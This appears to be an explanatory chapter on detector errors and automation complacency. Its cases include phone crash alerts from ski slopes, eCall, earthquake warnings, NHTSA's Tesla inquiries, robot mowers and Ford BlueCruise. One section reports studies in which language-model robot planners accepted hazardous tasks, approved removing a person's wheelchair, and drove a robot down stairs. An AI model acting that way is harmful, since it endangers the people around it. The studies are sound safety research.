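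These people fell about once every 56 days. If people who fall a hundredth as often used the same phones, and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine. Precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) measured in a high-risk group is a poor guide to the detector's precision when a company sells it to everyone.

### Crash detection on the ski slopes

Apple introduced Crash Detection with the iPhone 14 in September 2022. The feature calls the emergency services if the phone detects a severe car crash and the owner cannot respond. Apple (2022) said it trained the motion algorithms on more than a million hours of real driving and crash records. The feature uses an accelerometer that measures forces of up to 256 g, a gyroscope, a barometer that can detect a change in cabin pressure, GPS for changes in speed, and a microphone for loud noises.

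Apple also used emergency calls to find out which impacts had been real crashes and to improve the algorithm. According to company documents seen by the Wall Street Journal and quoted in Jalopnik's *Car Crashes Were The Star Of Apple's Big iPhone Event*, Apple devices had registered more than 10 million suspected impacts before the launch, and more than 50,000 of them included a call to 911. A call is decent evidence that an impact was serious, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it was not, because a driver who has lost consciousness, the person the feature is meant for, cannot call.

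Between 18 September and 9 October 2022, iPhones made 12 false alarm calls to one Ohio emergency centre while their owners rode a roller coaster at the Kings Island park, according to the University of Cincinnati's *WCPO* (2022). Ski resorts later produced false alarms too. A dispatch official explained one way this happens in Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023). The phone registers the motion of a chairlift as a car journey, and when the owner skis down, the sudden stop at the bottom can resemble a collision even if the owner doesn't fall.

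The dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, which has four ski resorts, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November, 338 in December and 524 in January (about 17 a day), according to the Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. Nearby Pitkin County was getting 15 to 20 a day from its four ski areas, KUNC (2023) reported. In Cook County, Minnesota, the sheriff counted 155 false calls from 1 December onwards, according to FOX 29's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. The county has one dispatcher on duty at a time, and the sheriff told Fox Business that the false calls had taken nearly 30 hours of work, or about 12 minutes each.

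Local officials disagreed about how much harm this did. Trina Dummer, who ran the Summit County centre, told KUNC that it was "absolutely diverting essential resources" from people who needed them. The sheriff of neighbouring Grand County told The Colorado Sun that the calls were time-consuming but had not affected operations, because dispatchers could often screen them without calling back. A phone can also give its owner time to cancel an alert before it calls, but many skiers did not know their phones were sending alerts.

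In terms of the worked example, a ski slope has a base rate of car crashes close to zero and a false-alarm rate far above average. Apple's description of its training data mentions driving, and if the data contained few ski runs, skiing was also a distribution shift. A stricter threshold everywhere would reduce false calls but also miss more crashes on roads. A better remedy is to use more information, such as whether the phone has just gone up a mountain at the speed of a chairlift.

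According to MacRumors (2023), Apple updated the software in late 2022 and told reporters that the changes had optimised the feature to reduce false calls. Apple also sent four staff to watch the Summit County dispatchers for a day. MacRumors could not tell whether the updates had worked. The Summit County figures rose from November to January, but the number of skiers and the number of new iPhones after Christmas presumably rose too.

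Apple said in early 2023 that Crash Detection had "already contributed to saving several lives". iMore's *Crash-detection alerts from an Apple Watch helped save victims* describes a crash in Ontario after which two people went to hospital, one with major injuries. The article also mentions a Wall Street Journal test in which the feature did not respond, and Apple tells owners that it cannot detect every crash. None of this gives a detection rate, and although dispatch centres have records of the false calls, nobody keeps a list of crashes that a phone failed to report.

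### The same problem without machine learning

New types of car in Europe have carried a simpler system, eCall, since 2018. The car calls the emergency number and sends its location, often when the airbag inflates. Engineers chose that trigger by hand, but two thirds of activations in the UK are still false alarms, according to the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025). In Finland, the transport agency Traficom put the share at 80 per cent, and at up to 94 per cent for calls that people make by pressing the car's button. Some of those people were apparently testing the button, since the Finnish emergency agency asks drivers not to. In Bavaria, control centres report that more than 90 per cent of calls from automatic systems are false, according to the trade publication Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* (2025).

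Even a mostly hand-designed trigger can therefore send dispatchers many false alarms, because real crashes are rare. When the trigger is learned, it is also harder to list in advance the events that will set it off. Engineers can list the events that inflate an airbag, but nobody had listed riding a chairlift as an event that would make a phone report a crash.

Evidence on whether automatic crash calls save lives is mixed. The Finnish study credited eCall with preventing road deaths. In Sweden, the government agency Trafikanalys (2024) found no benefit in 2022 and 2023. After automatic calls, help took 14.0 minutes to arrive and 1.8 per cent of casualties died, compared with 11.9 minutes and 1.3 per cent after conventional calls. The difference in death rates is within the margin of error. The comparison is also biased against eCall if automatic calls come more often from remote roads, where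 no passer-by is around to phone and ambulances have further to drive.

### Earthquake alerts in Turkey

A missed detection can also happen when a system detects an event but gets its size wrong. Google's earthquake alerts use the accelerometers in Android phones. When many phones in one area shake in a pattern that fits an earthquake, Google's servers estimate its location and magnitude, predict how strongly the ground will shake in each place, and send warnings to phones the waves have not yet reached. A "Take Action" alert, for strong shaking, fills the screen and makes a loud noise even if the phone is silenced. A "Be Aware" alert, for light shaking, looks like an ordinary notification.

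At 4.17 in the morning on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey. Google's Android earthquake alert system detected it but estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9, and so predicted strong shaking over too small an area. The earthquake released more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.9. BBC News reported in July 2025 that the system sent only 469 Take Action alerts for this earthquake. Google said that about half a million people received a quieter type of alert, at an hour when most were asleep.

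Google later changed its algorithms and reran them on the recorded data. *Global Earthquake Detection and Warning Using Android Phones* (Allen, Barski and colleagues, Science, 2025) reported that the revised system would have sent 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. This shows that the phones had recorded enough to justify a strong warning and that the fault was in the processing. It is weaker evidence of how the revised system would perform in the next great earthquake, because the engineers already knew what had happened in this one when they made the changes.

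The detector appears to be mostly hand-designed. Seismologists and engineers chose the features of the shaking and the physical model of the waves, then fitted the numerical settings to past earthquakes. The fitted settings can still fail in the way the previous section described, because past data contain few very large earthquakes. Over the system's first three years, the typical error in its first magnitude estimate fell from 0.5 to 0.25. This average mostly reflects moderate earthquakes, so it does not reveal an error of about 3.

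The wider record is good. Allen and colleagues count 1,279 events that led to alerts up to March 2024, of which three were false. Thunderstorms triggered two of these, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate triggered the third. Among more than a million users who answered a survey after an alert, 85 per cent had felt shaking, and 36 per cent had received the alert before the shaking began. False alarms are so rare because the server requires many phones to detect shaking, so a single phone on a chairlift cannot trigger an alert. This requirement delays alerts slightly, and it does not correct a faulty magnitude estimate that is applied to all the phones' data.

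### The smoke alarm that a wave could silence

The Nest Protect was a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm whose Nest Wave feature let an owner silence a false alarm by waving an arm beneath it. The feature was meant to improve safety, because people take the batteries out of alarms that go off during ordinary cooking. The National Fire Protection Association, a US standards body, finds that the death rate in reported home fires is less than half as high in homes with working smoke alarms as in homes without them.

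In April 2014 Nest stopped selling its smoke alarm because its own laboratory tests suggested that movement nearby could accidentally trigger the alarm's gesture control. During a real fire, people moving beneath the alarm might then delay the warning. CPSC announced a recall of about 440,000 units the following month. Nest had received no reports of injuries or damage. A software update switched the gesture control off, and units with a network connection received it automatically.

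The recall notice does not mention a trained model, and the gesture detector may have been ordinary rules applied to a motion signal. The case matters because a false alarm in the gesture detector (a "wave" that nobody meant) could become a missed detection for the whole product, even if the smoke sensor worked perfectly. If the smoke sensor detects 99 per cent of fires but someone's movement silences the alarm in 2 per cent of those cases, the product warns people of 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97 per cent, of fires. Testing either part alone would not give that figure. A maker could reduce the danger by ignoring gestures once the smoke passes a second, higher level, since people are most likely to need a silencing feature for thin smoke from cooking.

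### From sensor to movement

A product that moves goes through several steps between sensing and acting, and errors can occur at each one. In a car with camera-based driver assistance, the camera records an image, and perception software, which is usually learned, finds objects in it and estimates where they are. Tracking software matches detections of the same object across successive images. A planner then picks a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into steering and braking. Glare can spoil the image, the perception software can label a shadow as an obstacle, the tracker can lose a car it had been following, and the planner can choose a bad path or speed even when its inputs are correct.

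A correct detection can still come too late to prevent an injury. Suppose a mower moves at half a metre per second and its blade takes two seconds to stop. To avoid reacting to brief false detections, the software waits until the detector reports a person in three consecutive images, which adds 0.3 seconds. If the mower keeps rolling until the blade stops, it travels about 1.2 metres after the first detection. If the detector first recognises a child at one metre, the mower would reach the child while the blade is still turning, even though a test on images would count the detection as a success. The waiting rule removes false alarms that last for a single image, but it does little about those caused by a shadow that stays in view.

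Three US inquiries into Tesla's driver-assistance systems involve errors at different points along this chain. Tesla's cars use cameras and neural networks to interpret their surroundings, so each system under investigation includes a learned component. But NHTSA has not publicly traced the incidents to a particular component, and some of the faults may lie in rules that engineers wrote.

#### Unexpected braking

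The first inquiry concerned false alarms in 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Owners complained that the car slowed suddenly on an empty road while cruise control or a more advanced assistance system was on. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), in the typical complaint the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds at highway speed. Many people mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. The feature involved was separate from automatic emergency braking, which sounds a warning when it intervenes.

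NHTSA opened the inquiry in February 2022, when it had 314 complaints. By the end it had 1,182, and Tesla had supplied another 25,731 reports, some of them duplicates. The agency found that some behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's move in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may have caused much of the decline, but the counts also partly reflect publicity, since complaints had risen and fallen with news coverage.

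Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the closure on 2 July 2026. NHTSA said it closed the case because it had identified no crashes, the cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a stop, drivers typically overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the gap to the car behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. The agency called this a "low demonstrated hazard" and added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

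A rough calculation shows why the gap to the car behind matters. Suppose a Tesla slows by 15 miles per hour, or 6.7 metres per second, and the driver behind brakes in the same way 1.5 seconds later. The gap shrinks by 6.7 × 1.5, or about 10 metres. A car following two seconds behind at 70 miles per hour has a gap of about 63 metres, but one tailgating at 8 metres would hit the Tesla. With roughly 25,900 separate reports and no crashes, the true rate is probably below 1 crash in 8,600 such events, if the reports are independent and a crash would have appeared among them. The second condition is doubtful, because a driver who runs into the back of a Tesla may not know why it slowed.

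#### Poor visibility

The second inquiry covers missed detections in glare, fog and dust, and the monitor that should warn the driver when the cameras' view is poor. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crash reports and has since reviewed nine crashes, which the previous section described. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall decision. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, and NHTSA listed six more incidents to examine. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

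Two errors seem to have coincided. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the monitor meant to detect poor visibility either missed the problem or warned the driver too late. A working monitor would have warned the driver in time, but when glare causes both to fail, the driver gets no sign that anything is wrong.

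Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 and one day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that some crashes may have gone uncounted as a result.

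On 2 July 2026, with the inquiry still open, NHTSA wrote to Tesla asking for more information. It requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. It also asked about "direct photon counting", which Tesla has said removes the problem of glare, and whether it would have helped in each crash. For every type of poor visibility, Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise the condition, alert the driver and hand over control. These times matter more than whether an alert appears at all, because a car travelling at 70 miles per hour covers 31 metres each second.

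NHTSA closed an inquiry into Tesla's remote parking feature in April 2026 after software updates, some of which aimed to reduce errors from snow or condensation on the cameras, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

#### Traffic violations

The third inquiry covers cars that broke traffic law with Full Self-Driving switched on. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the inquiry on 7 October 2025 for an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The agency had 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In six of the crashes, a car entered an intersection against a red light and hit other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. Other reports described cars that turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or went straight from a turn-only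 lane.

It is unclear which part of the driving system caused these errors. In some complaints, the car's display reportedly showed the wrong signal colour, which suggests a perception error. In other incidents, the car stopped fully at the red light and then drove on. It may have misread the light after stopping, taken a green light for another lane as its own, or recognised the red and moved off because of a planning error. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so the problem may be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action at that intersection, but this does not show how many others have the same features.

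By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from the company and 4 media reports, and it had added railway crossings to the inquiry. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include how the system classified the signals and signs, whether it was right, whether its reading conflicted with its map, what it planned to do, what it told the driver, and when the driver braked or steered. Engineers need this information to tell a perception error from a planning error. NHTSA also requested the miles driven with the system on, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

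The agency is mainly asking whether drivers had time to intervene. Tesla classes the system as partial automation that needs an attentive driver at all times, and the driver remains legally responsible. But a driver who has watched the car stop correctly at a red light has little reason to expect it to set off again, and even an attentive person may react too late. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to supply part of the material. In early September the inquiry was still at its preliminary stage, with no recall, according to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina.

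#### Crashes prevented

Braking systems that detect obstacles have also prevented many crashes. In *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates*, Jessica Cicchino (2017) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about 50 per cent less often than the same models without them. The reduction was 56 per cent for crashes with injuries. The systems came from several makers and used various sensors, so the study does not show how much of the benefit is due to machine learning. Still, a maker that responded to complaints about false braking by making the system much less sensitive could cause more harm through missed obstacles than it prevented.

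The benefit of more extensive automation is less clear. Sina reports that Tesla claims one major crash per 5.3 million miles for Full Self-Driving, a lower rate than the average human driver's. Critics reply that people use the system mostly on simpler roads such as highways, while the average for human drivers includes city streets, night and bad weather. A fair comparison would match the roads and conditions.

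### Robot mowers and hedgehogs

Controlled tests avoid the problem of missing reports because the researcher knows what was in front of the machine. Stiftung Warentest ran one such test with child dummies. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) tested 18 robot mower models on hedgehogs that had already died. They used animals of four weight classes, placed each in three positions, and graded the damage.

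Every mower had to touch a hedgehog before responding. None detected the young animals weighing less than 200 grams, which were probably too low or too light to trip the sensors. Some models caused severe damage, while others consistently caused none. Blades that pivot on impact, a skid plate under the blades and front-wheel drive were all associated with less harm.

The 18 mowers had hand-designed contact sensors rather than learned detectors, so none could detect an animal before touching it. The newer camera models could. But the safest mowers did well largely because of their shape, and a skid plate works in the dark, when the lens is dirty, and on animals absent from the training data. If a maker adds a camera but leaves out the skid plate, the mower could detect more hedgehogs but cause worse injuries to those it fails to detect.

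The test used dead hedgehogs, which lie still, while live ones may run or curl up. It therefore measured what happens on contact, but not how often contact occurs. Hedgehogs are active at night, so an owner can prevent most encounters by running the mower only in daylight, whatever sensors it has.

### Home robots that run on language models

Some experimental home robots use a language model to plan their actions. A person gives an instruction, the model writes a series of steps such as "go to the kitchen" and "pick up the cup", and other software turns each step into movement. These robots may have no danger score for an engineer to compare with a threshold. The nearest equivalent is the model's response to an instruction, where accepting a dangerous one is a missed detection and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm.

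In *SafeAgentBench*, Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested such planners in a simulated home on several hundred tasks, some safe and some hazardous, such as ones that could start a fire. The planners were fairly good at the safe tasks, but even the most cautious refused only about a tenth of the hazardous ones. Changing the language model made little difference. A planner that refuses so little will rarely annoy its owner by rejecting a safe task, but it will miss most hazards, like a smoke alarm with a very high threshold.

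Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked several popular chat models whether a robot should carry out particular tasks. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm, and several accepted an instruction to take away a person's wheelchair, crutches or cane. The researchers collected only text answers and did not test physical robots, so the results do not show how often a complete product would do these things. A product could have a separate check that blocks a harmful plan, or motors too weak to carry it out.

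For *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put language models in charge of a real robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a distance sensor, and set household tasks built around fetching butter. The robot had to find the package, notice when the person who had asked for it had moved, and wait for someone to take it. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, compared with 95 per cent for people controlling the same robot remotely. The robot also fell down stairs, in some cases because the model had not properly used what the camera showed.

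All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable, so the scores no longer show what a home robot could do today. Preventing the fall down the stairs is easier than predicting it. Ordinary robot vacuums have downward-facing infrared sensors and a simple rule that stops the wheels when the sensors no longer detect the floor, and that rule can also override a language model's plan.

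## How people over-rely on, misread and misuse automated products

A product can be dangerous even when its camera, software and brakes all work as designed, because its safety may also depend on a person's attention. A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed but needs its driver's constant supervision, and drivers tend to watch less closely the longer nothing goes wrong. A robot vacuum's floor sensor, by contrast, works as well on its thousandth trip past the stairs as on its first.

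### How reliable automation leads to accidents

Suppose a parent buys the camera-guided mower and spends the first few weekends watching it stop for the dog, a football and a toddler. By June it has stopped correctly 200 times, all in daylight. The parent now believes it can detect a child at any time, and cooks lunch while it runs. One evening at dusk it fails to detect the toddler. When the parent looks up, the mower is a metre from the child and will reach them in two seconds.

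Because the mower had performed well, the parent paid less attention to it and misunderstood its limits. The mower then returned control without warning, in conditions it handled badly, and the parent had too little time to take over.

Complacency is the habit of checking an automated system too little because it has worked well so far. Mode confusion is a mistake about what the system is doing. For example, an owner may assume that a motionless robot mower is off and reach under it when it is only waiting for the rain to stop.

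"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how automation affects the people who supervise it, and deals mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over in situations it cannot handle. People are bad at watching a process in which little happens, and their manual skills fade through disuse. They also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training. Car buyers get a manual instead of the training that plant operators receive.

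A rough formula shows how an improvement can backfire:

crashes = situations the system cannot handle × chance that the driver fails to step in

Imagined figures for three cars show how partial automation can increase danger, if each car crashes whenever its driver misses a call for help. The first car needs help every 10 miles, which keeps its driver alert, and the driver misses 1 call in 10,000. That makes 10 crashes in a million miles. The second needs help only every 1,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and misses 1 call in 50, which makes 20 crashes over the same distance. The third needs help once in a million miles, so it crashes only once even if its driver is asleep. The second car is the most dangerous because it still needs help fairly often after its driver has stopped paying close attention.

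Drivers can have very little time to intervene. At 70 miles per hour, a stopped car that comes into view 5 seconds ahead is 156 metres away. Stopping takes 70 metres if the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so the driver must start braking within about 2.8 seconds. A driver who looks down for 2 seconds just as the stopped car comes into view, then takes another 1.5 seconds to react, will hit it at about 40 miles per hour.

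Looking away from the road also slows drivers' reactions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate cars, reviews the research in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). In a 2006 simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, people driving manually took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after glancing inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

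Expectations also affect how well people notice hazards. In one laboratory study, where half of the road clips contained a hazard, people needed less than half a second of video to detect hazards with 80 per cent accuracy. In another, where only 1 per cent of the clips contained one, viewers missed 57 per cent of the hazards after a brief look. A driver whose car has handled the last thousand miles has expectations closer to those of the second group.

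### The Autopilot investigation

Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA began investigating on 13 August 2021, after eleven incidents in which Teslas with Autosteer on encountered stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

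| What NHTSA found | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident, leaving cruise control on | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
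| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The agency based its conclusions on the first three groups, which add up to 467 crashes and 14 deaths. All of the deaths were in the first group.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. That time was at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was 10 seconds or more, and less than 2 seconds in only 8. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's reaction, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

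These figures come from crash files, which over-represent inattentive drivers because a driver who looks up in time usually avoids the crash. People driving manually also hit things they could have seen. The figures describe how the crashes happened, but not how many extra crashes Autopilot caused. The total number of crashes doesn't establish that either, because nobody had a reliable count of crashes per mile. The data Tesla received automatically came mostly from crashes in which an airbag or a similar device fired, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police report.

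Better evidence against the design is that drivers could meet the car's attention requirement and still fail to react before a crash. Autopilot inferred attention largely from small turning forces on the steering wheel. According to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*, an earlier stage of the inquiry examined 11 crashes in which the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last 2 to 5 seconds. In nine of them, the car gave no attention alert until the final minute, and in four it gave none at all.

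The 111 accidental switch-offs look like mode confusion. Autosteer resisted a driver who tried to adjust the steering, and turned off if the driver pushed hard enough. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while it drifted out of the lane. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within 5 seconds of the override. Other makers' systems that the agency tested paused their steering while the driver made a correction, then resumed automatically.

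NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation on 25 April, concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving. The agency said this created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

### The recall of two million cars

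Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 covering 2,031,220 cars, all those it had built for the US with any version of Autosteer. The company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but said it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. The remedy was a software update. Depending on the car's hardware, it made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, added checks for drivers who used it away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

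NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as having received the update, or 98.8 per cent of those recalled. That is a much higher share than recalls requiring a garage visit usually reach. But the figure counts only installations, and drivers of updated cars may still not watch the road.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot recall remedy on the day it closed the original case. It had found 20 crashes of the same three kinds in updated cars. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When the agency tested cars with the camera obscured, it could not identify a difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

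Twenty crashes are weak evidence that the remedy failed. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in these categories, or about 18 a month, while 20 in four and a half months is fewer than 5 a month. That comparison overstates the benefit of the update, because cars received it at different times and crash reports arrive late. The camera test is stronger evidence, but it covers only one condition.

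NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a standalone product in the US and Canada in January 2026 and steered buyers towards its paid Full Self-Driving subscription.

Outsiders can't easily update the crash count. On 14 April 2025, a Tesla Model Y left Interstate 35 in Missouri at 73 miles per hour and hit a guardrail, killing its driver. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance. In *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a report in which Tesla told NHTSA that its driver-assistance system was engaged. Tesla redacted the account of what happened, so readers can't tell whether the driver had overridden the steering, fallen ill or looked away.

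### What drivers learn in a month

Studies of volunteer drivers avoid the selection problem in crash files because researchers also record the uneventful miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, ran two such studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and reported the results in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

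In the first study, 29 people drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car received two software updates over the three years of the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by version. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used devices more often with the automation on than off. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout, even though its cars had an updated attention reminder. The researchers had recruited people who drove more on highways for that group, so they could not attribute the difference to the software. Drivers also chose when to switch the automation on, and some may have chosen quiet stretches where they would have been distracted anyway.

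The second study shows how drivers can learn the wrong lesson from a warning. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. About half the time, the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register.

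Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent and escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64 per cent. Drivers looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each alert, having learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel. The warnings had trained them to satisfy the sensor, so the fall in escalations does not show that they had become more careful. The group was small, and a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked someone out of the feature, so the percentages may not hold for Tesla owners in general.

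More capable systems may make this worse. The NTSB cites 2025 work by Reagan and colleagues, who found that drivers did considerably more tasks unrelated to driving with a later system than with an earlier one from the same maker. The later system could steer for longer without interruption. This pattern follows from Bainbridge's argument.

Drivers seem to stay more engaged when partial automation lets them share the steering. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers whose cars let them make small steering corrections were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The study asked people what they would do, which may differ from what they do on the road.

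Evidence about crashes is more limited. IIHS (2024) found little sign in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions, with the clearest results for BMW and Nissan models. The institute's president compared the technology to power windows, a convenience feature. Automatic emergency braking did much better in the institute's research. One likely reason is that it acts only when the driver has failed to, whereas partial automation takes over the part of driving that keeps people occupied.

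### Monitoring the driver's eyes

A camera aimed at the driver's face measures attention more directly than a sensor in the steering wheel, but two fatal crashes in 2024 show that it can still fail. In both crashes, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour while using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. Three people in the other vehicles died.

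In San Antonio, the stopped car was in clear view for about 12 seconds. The Ford's monitor recorded where its driver looked in the last five:

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The monitor gave its first warning after the driver had looked away for five seconds without a break, and each glance at the road restarted the count. He spent four of the last five seconds before impact looking at the screen, and the software still classified him as attentive. He had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and the NTSB found evidence that he understood the system's limits, but he still looked away from the road.

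The Philadelphia driver appeared to be looking straight ahead for the last five seconds before the crash, but a picture from the cabin camera showed her holding what seemed to be a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position and asked him to look at a phone there, the monitor classified him as looking at the windscreen. This crash is weaker evidence about automation because the driver was also drunk and driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

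Europe already has better rules. A car can earn top marks from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, only if it warns a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds at a stretch or for 10 seconds in total within any 30. The count resets only after the driver looks at the road for a full 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so such a monitor would probably have given him an extra warning, although he might have ignored it too. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The US has no such standard, and NTSB has asked NHTSA to write one.

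Ford replied that nobody had found quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, according to Collision Repair Mag. That may well be true, but the two crashes still happened. In an engineering analysis of the system, NHTSA has identified 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports involving BlueCruise cars and comparable Fords.

### The dispute over responsibility

Tesla's recall report states the makers' position that the driver operates the vehicle, must keep both hands on the wheel and must intervene when necessary. A reasonable argument for this position is that if a company clearly explains a product's limits and the buyer accepts them, the buyer should answer for ignoring them. People buy chainsaws and kitchen knives knowing that they have to use them carefully, and no design can protect everyone from a person who drives drunk. Drivers also text in cars with no automation. Stricter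 monitoring burdens careful people too, as the Model 3 volunteers found when the car warned them despite a hand on the wheel.

A maker that knows people stop watching reliable machines should expect inattention as a form of foreseeable misuse, just as a toy maker should expect toddlers to chew toys. ISO/IEC Guide 51, international guidance for writers of safety standards, puts protective measures in a fixed order. The maker first designs out as much of the hazard as possible, then adds guards against what remains, and uses warnings only for whatever is left. Warnings come last because they work only if a person reads, remembers and obeys them every time.

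Ford's hands-free mode, BlueCruise, is an example of the first step because it switches on only on roads Ford has approved, so drivers don't have to judge where it is safe. Tesla intended Autosteer for controlled-access highways but let people use it elsewhere, and the recall added checks for use on other roads. Emergency braking and driver monitoring are guards, and the NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off the braking while BlueCruise was on. Ford also let drivers set the speed up to 20 miles per hour above the limit. The board wrote that expecting drivers to weigh the system's weaknesses for themselves "is not an effective safety strategy".

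None of this excuses the driver. The NTSB blamed both Ford drivers and also criticised Ford's design, and the two judgements are compatible. In practice, the sides disagree about whether a maker could have prevented much of the misuse with little inconvenience to careful users. It fairly clearly could have when a 0.2-second glance is enough to reset a timer. It is harder to say how far a maker must go to protect a drunk driver from herself, though a speed cap in work zones would also have protected the people she hit.

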